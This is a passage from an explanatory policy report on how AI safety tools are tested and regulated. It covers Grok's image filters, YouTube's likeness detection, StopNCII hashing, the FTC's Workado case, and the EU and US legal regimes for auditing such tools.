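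However, hacking doesn't explain the images that, according to Vergnolle, people got with simple text prompts. She concludes that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites legal claims that xAI lacked industry-standard protections and accusations that it trained Grok on child abuse material, all of which remain allegations. xAI's product choices are easier to establish, since it openly marketed a "spicy" mode. A service that permits sexual images of invented adults has to distinguish them from images of real people every time, which a service that refuses all sexual images doesn't have to do.

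### What journalists found

On the day X announced the restrictions, reporters testing them could still use a free account on the Grok app to generate revealing images of a person in a bikini, according to techyes. The Washington Times (2026) also noted multiple reports that the change wasn't yet working.

These tests contradict Bloomberg's report more clearly than they contradict X's own statement. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI was disabling the ability to use Grok for such images. X's statement concerned Grok on X, and the reporters had used the app. X may have done exactly what it promised while the same company offered much the same feature elsewhere for free, although it makes little difference to the woman in the picture which version of Grok produced it.

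A test on the first evening also can't show what happened after the company finished the change. A few attempts can't establish a failure rate, just as ten clips couldn't for a video detector. Journalists need only one image to disprove a claim that something is now impossible, but measuring an improvement takes hundreds of attempts, repeated after each update.

### What the regulators could demand

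Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, opened a formal investigation a week later and then sent X legally binding requests for information (Ofcom, 2026). X can be fined if its answers are inaccurate, incomplete or late. Ofcom could therefore obtain records that reporters can't see, such as the requests Grok refused, the thresholds in use and any tests X ran before it released the feature. Ofcom says it can't give ongoing updates on an open case, so outsiders don't know which of these records it requested.

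The Online Safety Act covers services where users can encounter each other's content. It generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic. In February, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which reporters had used in January, although it was considering whether to examine xAI's age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a wider investigation into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

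In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to focus on whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says it had found that, in certain conditions, accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X. X fixed this immediately. The problem wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, and Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to children. As of the October update, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

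The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It will assess whether X examined and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). EU law also required X to send the Commission a risk report before introducing features that would critically affect those risks. The Commission can request evidence, conduct interviews, inspect X's precautions and accept remedies, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* (2026).

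Some of this evidence is already public. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Anyone can check these reports without access to the filter. They show whether the company had considered the danger, but not how well its software worked.

The Commission had asked X about Grok the previous September, including about antisemitic content, according to IT-Online. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other breaches. One was giving researchers too little access to data, and more access would have made the scale of the Grok problem easier to measure. On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the outcome of the Grok case as open.

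Both cases are mainly about whether X assessed the risks and took suitable steps, and neither is designed to measure the filter's error rate. A regulator could fine X over what it failed to do in December 2025 even if the filter now works well, or clear X although some images still get through.

### When the test is itself a crime

Outside testers face a legal problem that doesn't arise with essay detectors. In the UK it is illegal to possess an intimate image of a child, even one made by AI. According to Ofcom, it has also been illegal since 6 February 2026 to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent. A researcher who uploads a photo of a stranger and asks Grok to undress the person in it may commit an offence even if Grok refuses.

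Testers can lawfully check how a filter handles photos of adults by using willing volunteers. A filter that can't detect consent should treat a volunteer's photo the same as a stranger's, so the test is fair. Testers can also use an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz did this as the EU ban took effect, uploading a realistic picture of a woman to ten popular "nudifier" websites, which undress people in photos. Eight sites removed items of clothing and six undressed her fully without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

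The woman wasn't real, but the sites showed no sign of checking that, which weakens any defence that nobody's rights were at stake. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. These sites are a different kind of business from Grok, and their results aren't evidence about Grok's filters, but the same method would work on Grok.

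That alternative isn't available for images of children, because sexual images of an invented child are also illegal. Developers face the same obstacle, so a company can train its model to refuse these requests and still have no lawful way to measure how often it produces the images. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament explains that developers can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that a correction works.

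The British government's response is to authorise people to test AI models for child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible, set out a legal defence for these testers in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Testers could include technology companies and child safety charities, and could examine a model before its release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. An expert group is meant to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers, who may find the work distressing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

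The scheme became law in the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026, but nobody is authorised to test under it until ministers make regulations that say who may do so and on what conditions. It is unclear whether they have made them. The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the Act would take effect on 29 June, but in August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked section 72, which deals with child abuse image generators, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

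Even once the scheme is running, it will permit tests but not oblige companies to accept them. An authorised charity could presumably use a public chatbot as any customer does, but it would need the company's help to examine an unreleased model or see which stage of the filter had failed. A test before release also goes out of date quickly. X changed Grok's restrictions at least twice within about two weeks in January, so a certificate from December would have described a system that no longer existed. Some campaigners told the BBC that the government should do more.

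### Lawful images that filters block

A filter that refuses too much also causes harm, though usually less than one that refuses too little. It may block a swimwear shop's advert, a medical illustration, a painting or an adult's edit of her own photo. X's editing rule deliberately blocks adults' edits of their own photos.

As with detectors, the share of a filter's refusals that are mistaken depends on the base rate, here the share of requests that are prohibited. The table assumes a million requests and a hypothetical filter that blocks 95% of prohibited requests and 2% of lawful ones.

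| Share of requests that are prohibited | Prohibited requests blocked | Lawful requests blocked | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

Two-thirds of this filter's refusals would be wrong in ordinary use, but nearly all would be right during a surge of abuse like the one in January. A company could reasonably impose a strict filter in a crisis and relax it later, provided it first measured how often the filter refused legitimate requests and how often it allowed abusive ones.

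The balance should still favour blocking more than it does in a university, because someone whose advert is refused can hire a photographer, but a person can't get back an undressed picture of themselves once it has spread across X.

xAI is in the best position to count wrongful refusals, because it has the logs, but it has little reason to publish the number. Outside pressure runs the other way. A company that breaks the EU ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and the ban contains no matching penalty for refusing a lawful picture. Ofcom's case does still include section 22 of the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to consider freedom of expression, so Ofcom could ask X about over-blocking.

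Outsiders could measure this error without waiting for either regulator, because asking for a lawful image is not a crime. A consumer group could ask Grok for several hundred swimwear adverts and anatomical drawings of invented adults and count the refusals.

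## YouTube's search for copies of a person's face

YouTube's likeness detection searches new uploads for videos in which AI appears to have made or altered the face of someone who has signed up, and lets that person ask for removal. This leaves the person shown to judge whether they agreed to the video, which an image filter like Grok's can't confirm with them, but only once the video is online. To sign up, people have to give YouTube an identity document and a video of their own face.

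### How a person enrols

The process on YouTube's help page has six steps:

1. The user opens YouTube Studio, where people manage their channels, and agrees to a biometric search for their likeness.
2. They submit a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days.
3. YouTube makes a template of the face from this video and from images of the person in their own uploads.
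4. YouTube searches each new video once for the faces of everyone who has enrolled.
5. Possible matches appear in a list. For each one, the user can file a privacy complaint, make a copyright claim if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online.
6. YouTube decides whether to remove the video.

The template is a mathematical representation of the face, not a photograph, according to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*. Face-matching systems typically use a model that turns each face into a list of numbers, trained so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is:

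similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The system reports a match when the result exceeds a threshold. YouTube's help page doesn't give the similarity measure or threshold that YouTube uses.

YouTube says it asks for ID to prevent fraud and abuse. That is a good reason, because the results can include genuine footage. Without an identity check, a stalker could enrol a woman's face and receive a list of new videos she appears in.

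To find enrolled people, YouTube has to scan everyone else in the videos too, including children. YouTube says that it discards this data immediately and that the tool can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled. Unlike the software that hides pupils' faces, YouTube's tool has to work out whose face it has found.

### Who and what the search covers

YouTube first offered the tool to well-known creators and then, in October 2025, to members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos. In May 2026 it began opening the tool to all adults. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reports that YouTube counts almost any eligible user as a creator. Celebrities don't need a channel to use it, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). The tool is still experimental and isn't available in every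 country.

Children can't enrol, so the tool won't search for deepfakes of the pupils whom blackmailers and classmates target. These pupils or their guardians have to find a video themselves and report it.

The search also leaves out videos that were already on YouTube when the person enrolled, so someone who signs up because a fake has gone viral will not find that fake in the results. Because YouTube scans each upload only once, a fake that the system misses will presumably stay undetected even if YouTube later improves the model.

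YouTube's coverage of voices is newer and narrower than its coverage of faces. In September 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) described voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. In October, *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reported that YouTube would add speaking voices later in the year. On 4 December, YouTube began offering artists and their representatives a search for AI imitations of their singing voices, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026).

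A search that uses a voice only to confirm a face match will miss a video in which a fraudster puts a cloned speaking voice over stock footage, because the victim's face isn't in it. The victim can still file a privacy complaint, but has to find the video first.

### What a match means

A match means the system has classified a face in a video as an enrolled person's and as possibly altered by AI. Either classification can be wrong, and even if both are right, the video may be harmless.

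YouTube warns users that they may see real clips of themselves uploaded by other channels. It doesn't remove these under its privacy rules, although a copyright claim may succeed. A match may also be a parody, or a news report that shows a deepfake to debunk it.

The system may also match the wrong person. Suppose that YouTube scans ten million faces a day, that a million people have enrolled, and that the system wrongly matches one pair of faces in a billion:

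wrong matches per day = faces scanned × people enrolled × false match rate = 10,000

Each enrolled person would see a wrong match about once every 100 days, which is a minor nuisance. If ten million people enrolled, that rate would produce 100,000 wrong matches a day across the platform. The chance that a given face in a new video would match a stranger would rise from about one in 1,000 to one in 100. Checking for signs of AI should remove many of these matches. In practice, people with a twin or a close lookalike would also get more of the wrong matches than others.

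YouTube sensibly has a person review each match before anything happens to the video. The enrolled person knows at once whether the face is theirs, and usually whether they said those words. They are less impartial about parody, since a politician, for example, may sincerely regard a fair joke as harmful.

### Complaints, blocked videos and disputes

After a privacy complaint, the uploader gets a chance to trim the video, blur the face or take the video down. If the problem remains, YouTube considers whether the person is identifiable, whether the fake is realistic, and whether it is parody, satire or otherwise in the public interest. It also considers whether a well-known person appears to do something like commit a crime or endorse a product or candidate.

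Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. An uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds, listed in Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*:

- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- Nobody altered the video or made it with AI.
- The person doesn't appear in it.

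These grounds cover most of the ways a match can mislead, and a claim doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel. But the announcement gave no time limit for a decision, and a delay matters most just before an election.

The new likeness claims may also reveal more about the complainant than privacy complaints do. In its privacy guidelines, YouTube promises not to give the uploader a complainant's name. For likeness claims, however, Rijo reports that the video's details page will show who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. YouTube may treat the two procedures differently or obtain consent first. Someone hiding from an abusive former partner would need to know before filing whether the uploader will see their name.

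### The missing figures

YouTube has published very little about the tool's results. About four million Partner Program creators were eligible for it, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*, but that isn't the number who enrolled. In Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), YouTube says creators asked it to remove relatively few of the matched videos. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, described most matches as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

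He may be right, especially about creators whose fans make affectionate AI clips of them. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* takes the less favourable view that YouTube finds acting on matches harder than detecting them. Some users may also not bother to complain. One commenter quoted in Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) would have liked the tool more "if YouTube actually acted upon these kinds of reports".

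A low number of removals could mean that users found most matches harmless or that YouTube refused most of their requests. If 1,000 matches led to 20 removals, for example, users might have asked YouTube to remove only those 20 videos, or they might have asked it to remove 300 and been refused 280 times. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the number of matches, the share that showed the wrong person or genuine footage, and the number of requests made and granted. The share of disputes that uploaders win would show how often claims block videos by mistake.

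None of those figures would measure how many fakes the tool misses. YouTube tells users that an empty list is normal and "simply indicates" that it hasn't detected unauthorised use of their face. It also says the tool can miss altered videos, so an empty list is only weak reassurance. If the tool caught 80% of fakes, a person with one fake on the site would have a 20% chance of seeing an empty list.

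An independent tester could measure the miss rate with volunteers who enrol and agree to several deepfakes of themselves. The tester would upload the fakes, clearly labelled, and record which ones the tool found. With 300 fakes, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. However, volunteers would have to hand over their ID and a video of their face to enrol. The test would also be too small to measure a false match rate of one in a billion, for which only YouTube has enough data.

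It is also unclear who is using the tool. YouTube declined to tell Axios which officials, candidates and journalists were in the pilot it began in March 2026, or whether President Trump was among them. YouTube has good security reasons not to publish a list of enrolled journalists. But voters have an interest in knowing how often politicians ask it to remove videos, and it could publish that total without naming anyone.

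### The dispute over AI training

In late 2025 critics argued that Google, which owns YouTube, could use the enrolment data to train its AI models. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI* (2025) describes a CNBC report in which experts pointed to Google's privacy policy, which CNBC said lets Google train models on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that it had never used the enrolment data this way. It had no plans to change the policy but was considering clearer wording in the sign-up process.

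Vermillio, a company that sells its own likeness protection, argues in *YouTube Exploiting Your Likeness is not a “False Alarm”* that a policy that permits future use fails to protect people today, whatever YouTube does now. The title refers to YouTube's description of the concerns on X. Vermillio has a commercial reason to make people distrust YouTube's tool, but it is right to distinguish between what a company does and what its terms allow.

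The policy wording is weaker evidence than the critics suggest, because a video recorded for an identity check isn't public content. A creator's ordinary uploads are public, and Google trains AI on YouTube videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*. Creators who refuse to enrol therefore don't necessarily keep their faces out of Google's models, though they avoid giving Google an ID and a template linked to their legal name.

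In March 2026, YouTube said more explicitly in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that it does not use set-up data to train Google's generative models. Its help page adds the words "without your consent". Users can separately tick a box that lets YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve likeness detection, and can withdraw that permission later.

This addresses most of the original complaint, provided that "consent" always means a separate choice rather than a clause in the general terms. Outsiders can't check whether YouTube keeps its promise, because they can't see what goes into Google's training data.

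### What YouTube keeps

The table combines the help page for likeness detection with a more general Google page about identity checks.

| Data | How long the company keeps it | How the user can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Face video, legal name and face template | Up to three years after the user last signed in to YouTube | Turn off likeness detection or delete the account |
| Information from the ID, in the user's Google payments profile | No limit given | Delete it separately |
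| Scans of people who haven't enrolled | Discarded immediately | Not needed |
| ID or face video that a creator submitted for YouTube's advanced features | Up to two years, or longer after a policy violation | Delete it in the Google Account |

The three-year limit mainly affects abandoned accounts. Each time the user signs in, the three years start again, so YouTube can keep an active user's face data indefinitely.

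A user who turns the feature off loses their list of matches, but their ID information remains in the payments profile until they delete it there. YouTube may take up to 24 hours to stop searching.

While the feature is on, other people can see some of this data. If more than one person has enrolled through a channel, its managers and editors see each person's full legal name beside that person's matches. YouTube staff who review a removal request may see a still from the face video. This access helps people handle complaints correctly, but a creator who performs under a stage name should know about it before signing up.

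YouTube could keep less data. Once it has confirmed that the face and the ID belong to the same person, it has little obvious need for the ID information, unless the user also receives payments. It could search with the face template alone, though it would need to keep a reference picture if reviewers still wanted one.

### Matching pictures instead of faces

StopNCII, a free service run by the British online safety charity SWGfL, helps adults stop others from sharing intimate images of them. It doesn't need an ID or a face template. The user selects a picture on their own phone or computer, which calculates a hash of it, the kind of digital fingerprint that the Internet Watch Foundation made of the blackmailers' images. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which passes it to participating platforms. The platforms compare it with uploaded pictures and can remove a match that breaks their rules.

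For still images, StopNCII uses PDQ, a method Meta developed. PDQ shrinks the picture, converts it to shades of grey and records its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 of the 256 positions. Copies of the same picture differ in far fewer, even after someone has resized or compressed one of them. Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer positions.

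StopNCII's design greatly reduces the harm a leak could do. Someone who stole the hashes would get no names, faces or usable pictures from them, although anyone who already had a picture could check whether its hash was on the list.

StopNCII can find only copies of pictures the victim has. If someone makes ten deepfakes of a woman and she has a copy of one, its hash won't match the other nine. Heavy cropping or mirroring can also prevent a match. The main benefit people get from giving YouTube their biometric data is that its template can find fakes they have never seen, because it describes their face rather than a particular file.

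StopNCII is the better choice for a known intimate picture because it protects the victim without asking her to identify herself. It wouldn't help a doctor whose face keeps appearing in new videos advertising fake medicines, because each video is a different file and none is intimate.

### What can happen to stored documents

A breach at the chat platform Discord showed the danger of keeping identity documents. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed data held by an outside customer service provider. It said that photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs may have been exposed. The attackers claimed to have many more, which Discord denied.

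The Discord breach involved documents that users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. It did not concern deepfakes, and it is not evidence that Google protects its systems badly. In both the Discord and YouTube cases, people gave a platform sensitive documents to pass a check, and someone kept those documents afterwards.

A leak of YouTube's enrolment data could connect a person's legal name to a clear video of their face, which is useful for making a deepfake. This would do little further harm to a creator who has already published hundreds of hours of video, but a lot to someone who has never posted a picture of themselves. People like this are also less likely to be the target of a deepfake on YouTube, so opening the tool to nearly every adult brings in many users who benefit less and risk more.

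One creator quoted by Malwarebytes supported the tool "up until the ID upload". Privacy advocates also worry that the tool will get people used to giving biometric data to large platforms.

### Relying on YouTube's own tool

A user can leave YouTube's likeness detection in a few clicks, with no contract to end or archive to move, but finding a replacement is difficult. Only YouTube can check every video as users upload it. Outside companies such as Vermillio and Loti AI offer to search online for misuse of a client's likeness, but they generally have to work with what they can find in public, and YouTube still decides what to remove under its own rules.

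Vermillio argues, with some reason, that YouTube has a conflict of interest because it profits from distributing the videos it is supposed to police. MediaPost found an AI-generated advert featuring Tom Hanks running on YouTube in February 2025. Axios reported that YouTube has also considered letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness, as copyright owners already can from videos that use their work through its Content ID system. That might suit a singer with enthusiastic fans, but it would give the singer and YouTube a reason to leave fakes online. The likeness claims introduced in August don't offer a share of revenue.

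YouTube's tool also can't find a fake on TikTok or X. StopNCII can send one hash to many companies at little risk to the user, but sending a face template to them would give every company the person's biometric data. A single independent service could hold the templates and search several platforms, if the platforms gave it access to new uploads. People would need to enrol only once, but a breach of that service would expose everyone's template.

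## Who has the legal power to check the tools

Most of the missing figures on defensive AI, such as YouTube's removal rates, will become public only if the company that holds them decides to release them. Some laws let regulators, auditors, researchers or judges examine a tool without waiting for the company to publish. Legislators wrote most of these laws for other purposes, so each covers only some tools and some kinds of failure.

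### The accuracy claim that Workado couldn't support

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies whose advertising is misleading or unsubstantiated. In 2025 it used this power against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text to marketers, students and other writers.

Workado advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company neither built nor trained the model. It used a free one that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other plain text, including text from chatbots other than ChatGPT.

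The students had published separate test results for academic and non-academic writing. Workado took its 98.3% from the academic results and ran no tests of its own. On non-academic writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When it announced the case, the FTC gave the 53% as the detector's accuracy, and its complaint compares the tool to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the model's sensitivity. If that figure and the 74.5% come from the same test, and half the texts in it were human, the false positive rate follows from them:

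false positive rate = 1 + sensitivity − (2 × accuracy) = 1 + 0.532 − 1.49 = 4.2%

A coin toss would wrongly flag 50% of human texts. The model missed nearly half of the AI writing but, on these assumptions, correctly identified most human writing. Its performance was far below what Workado advertised, and a 4.2% false positive rate would be too high for accusing students.

Workado presented false positives as a benefit, saying on its website that its detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". A marketer who wants livelier copy might find that useful, but a student whose own writing was flagged would not.

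### What Workado has to do now

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The order doesn't take the detector off the market or make Workado pay anything. Under the proposed text, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado can't make claims about how well any of its detectors works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. It must also keep records of:

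- how it designed each test and why it chose those measures
- the test data, where they came from and how many items of each type they included
- what it did to keep training files out of the test
- why the test files suit the way customers are likely to use the product
- the statistical results, including counts of each kind of right and wrong answer.

An auditor would ask for much the same list, and the fourth item directly addresses the mistake in this case. But the order lets Workado's own qualified staff run the tests, and only the FTC has a right to see the records. The FTC can demand them with ten days' notice, and its staff may pose as customers. The order generally lasts 20 years.

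Customers may learn less. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The proposed order refers to such a provision by title but doesn't contain it, and the FTC's summary of the final order doesn't list it. Workado did have to email its subscribers about the settlement.

The FTC's power depends on what a company claims, so a vendor that gives no accuracy figure and makes only vague promises is harder to challenge. The FTC also acted late, since Workado advertised its detector's accuracy until June 2024 and the final order came in August 2025. People whose work the detector had wrongly flagged by then got nothing from the settlement.

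### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is meant to catch problems earlier. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, and anyone who supplies a system for one of them must manage its risks, document its design and data, build in logging and human oversight, and make it suitably accurate. The classification depends on the intended use, so the same deepfake detector may be high-risk when sold to police but not when sold to newsrooms.

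The list includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A detector that police use to judge whether a recording is genuine appears to fit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "law enforcement authority" broadly, to cover prosecutors, prisons and criminal courts. The category also covers anyone who uses such a system on an authority's behalf, which would include a private laboratory that police hire.

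Administrative work falls outside this category. If a European election authority used a detector only to have posts removed, as South Korea's does, the detector would probably not be high-risk under this category. It would be high-risk if police used it to investigate who made the posts.

In education, the list covers systems that monitor and detect prohibited behaviour during tests, such as software that watches students through a webcam. But the Commission's draft excludes software that checks homework and essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration, because students do this work unsupervised and the software examines it only afterwards. The draft doesn't mention AI-text detectors, but the same reasoning would exclude them when a university uses them on coursework.

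The list also covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, such as a system that proposes grades. This probably doesn't include detectors, even though a detector's score can lead to a mark of zero, because a detector estimates who wrote the essay, not how much the student learned. It is less clear whether the list covers detectors used on take-home exams. These exams are tests, but the draft requires both monitoring and detection, and a detector that examines the answers later doesn't monitor anyone.

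One exemption in the Commission's draft is hard to justify. In the draft's example, a person supervising an online test suspects a student and asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The draft treats the system as exempt because it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. But an unsure supervisor may rely heavily on the system's answer. A university could use the draft's reasoning to argue that a detector is exempt whenever a marker has raised doubts first.

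The list of high-risk uses doesn't include content moderation or software that hides pupils' faces, so a platform's deepfake detectors and filters aren't high-risk merely because they remove posts. YouTube's likeness detection is harder to classify, because it searches for particular people's faces and the list includes remote biometric identification.

### Late rules and self-assessment

For the police and education uses on the high-risk list, the Act lets the supplier assess its own system before selling it, so even a high-risk label doesn't guarantee an outside test. National authorities can later demand the documentation and, if that isn't enough, sometimes the source code. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

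These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments postponed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A police detector would normally be stand-alone, so European police can use one without being subject to the high-risk rules until December 2027. The European Parliament (2026) explains that the delay gives time for the necessary standards and support to be ready.

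The classification could still change. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission plans to adopt final ones by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. If coursework detectors stay outside the list, students will have to rely on data protection law and their university's own procedures. They won't have the AI Act's right to an explanation, which applies when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone.

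### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of platforms, but not of individual tools. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can demand data and access to premises. The audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations or why it won't follow them. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

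The Act also makes platforms publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. These audits test whether a platform has met its legal duties, and the Act sets no maximum error rate for a filter or detector. An auditor can therefore find that a platform has met its duty to report errors even if the platform's software makes many of them.

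The reported error rate can also be lower than the true one. A platform might count an automated removal as a mistake only if the user appeals and wins. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly, and users successfully appeal 1,000 of the wrongful removals. The platform would report an error rate of 1%, though the true rate is 10%. An auditor could estimate the true rate by having people review a random sample of the removed posts.

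The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting a client it hopes to keep. The Act limits this conflict. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't work for it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Similar rules have long applied to auditors of company accounts. A stronger arrangement would have the regulator pick the auditor and bill the platform, so that the platform couldn't drop an auditor over a critical report.

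Researchers can check the tools without relying on the platform's money. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms. They must be independent of commercial interests and must study systemic risks in the EU or how well platforms reduce them. A team could ask for a sample of removed and retained posts with the software's scores, then calculate the error rates at several thresholds. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. Platforms are likely to object to sharing their detectors' scores on these grounds.

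Neither power reaches Turnitin or Aidos, which aren't large online platforms. Both cover X, including its use of Grok.

### A 48-hour deadline without a test

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The law applies to both genuine and AI-made images, so a platform doesn't need a deepfake detector to decide whether an image is covered.

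The deadline nevertheless encourages automation. If a platform received 20,000 requests a day and each took six minutes to review, it would need 250 people working eight-hour shifts. Software can sort the requests and immediately remove the most obvious cases. Finding copies among millions of uploads also requires software, usually a hash-matching system like the one StopNCII uses.

The penalties push platforms to remove images in doubtful cases. The FTC enforces the duty and can seek more than $50,000 for a violation, while a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. If a request had only a 1% chance of being valid and the FTC punished every failure at $50,000, ignoring it would cost the platform an average of $500, while removing the image would cost almost nothing. The FTC will punish few failures, but the incentive still favours removal.

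Nobody has to test the software. The Act sets no limit on false positives, doesn't require an audit or a count of wrongful removals, and doesn't give the person who posted the image a right to appeal. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could use false requests to take down lawful material, including journalism.

Victims still need fast removal, so Congress could keep the deadline and require platforms to restore images removed by mistake. It could also require them to publish how many requests they receive, how many removals they reverse and how often they miss the deadline.

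### Machine evidence in US courts

A judge can examine a tool when someone relies on its output in court. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert witness to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have also considered whether someone has tested a method and what its known error rate is.

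An expert who uses a deepfake detector should expect questions about its false positive rate on similar recordings. If the answers are poor, the judge can exclude the evidence. Excluding it doesn't punish the vendor or stop police from using the detector to find leads.

Rule 702 applies less clearly when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

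Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would extend Rule 702's reliability standards to machine output offered without an expert witness. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

In their comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already presenting AI output without experts. Other commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, supported the rule's aims but argued that its wording would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule for AI evidence presented without an expert could lead parties to leave the expert out.

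The committee's redraft partly answers that objection. It would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the result, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests with low error rates. The other side would have to receive notice. A draft note tells judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
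- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the result
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it and, along with the opposing side, have access to it.

These questions would give vendors a reason to allow independent testing, since secrecy could make their product useless in court. But the redraft has no legal force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish it for another round of comments before consulting technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

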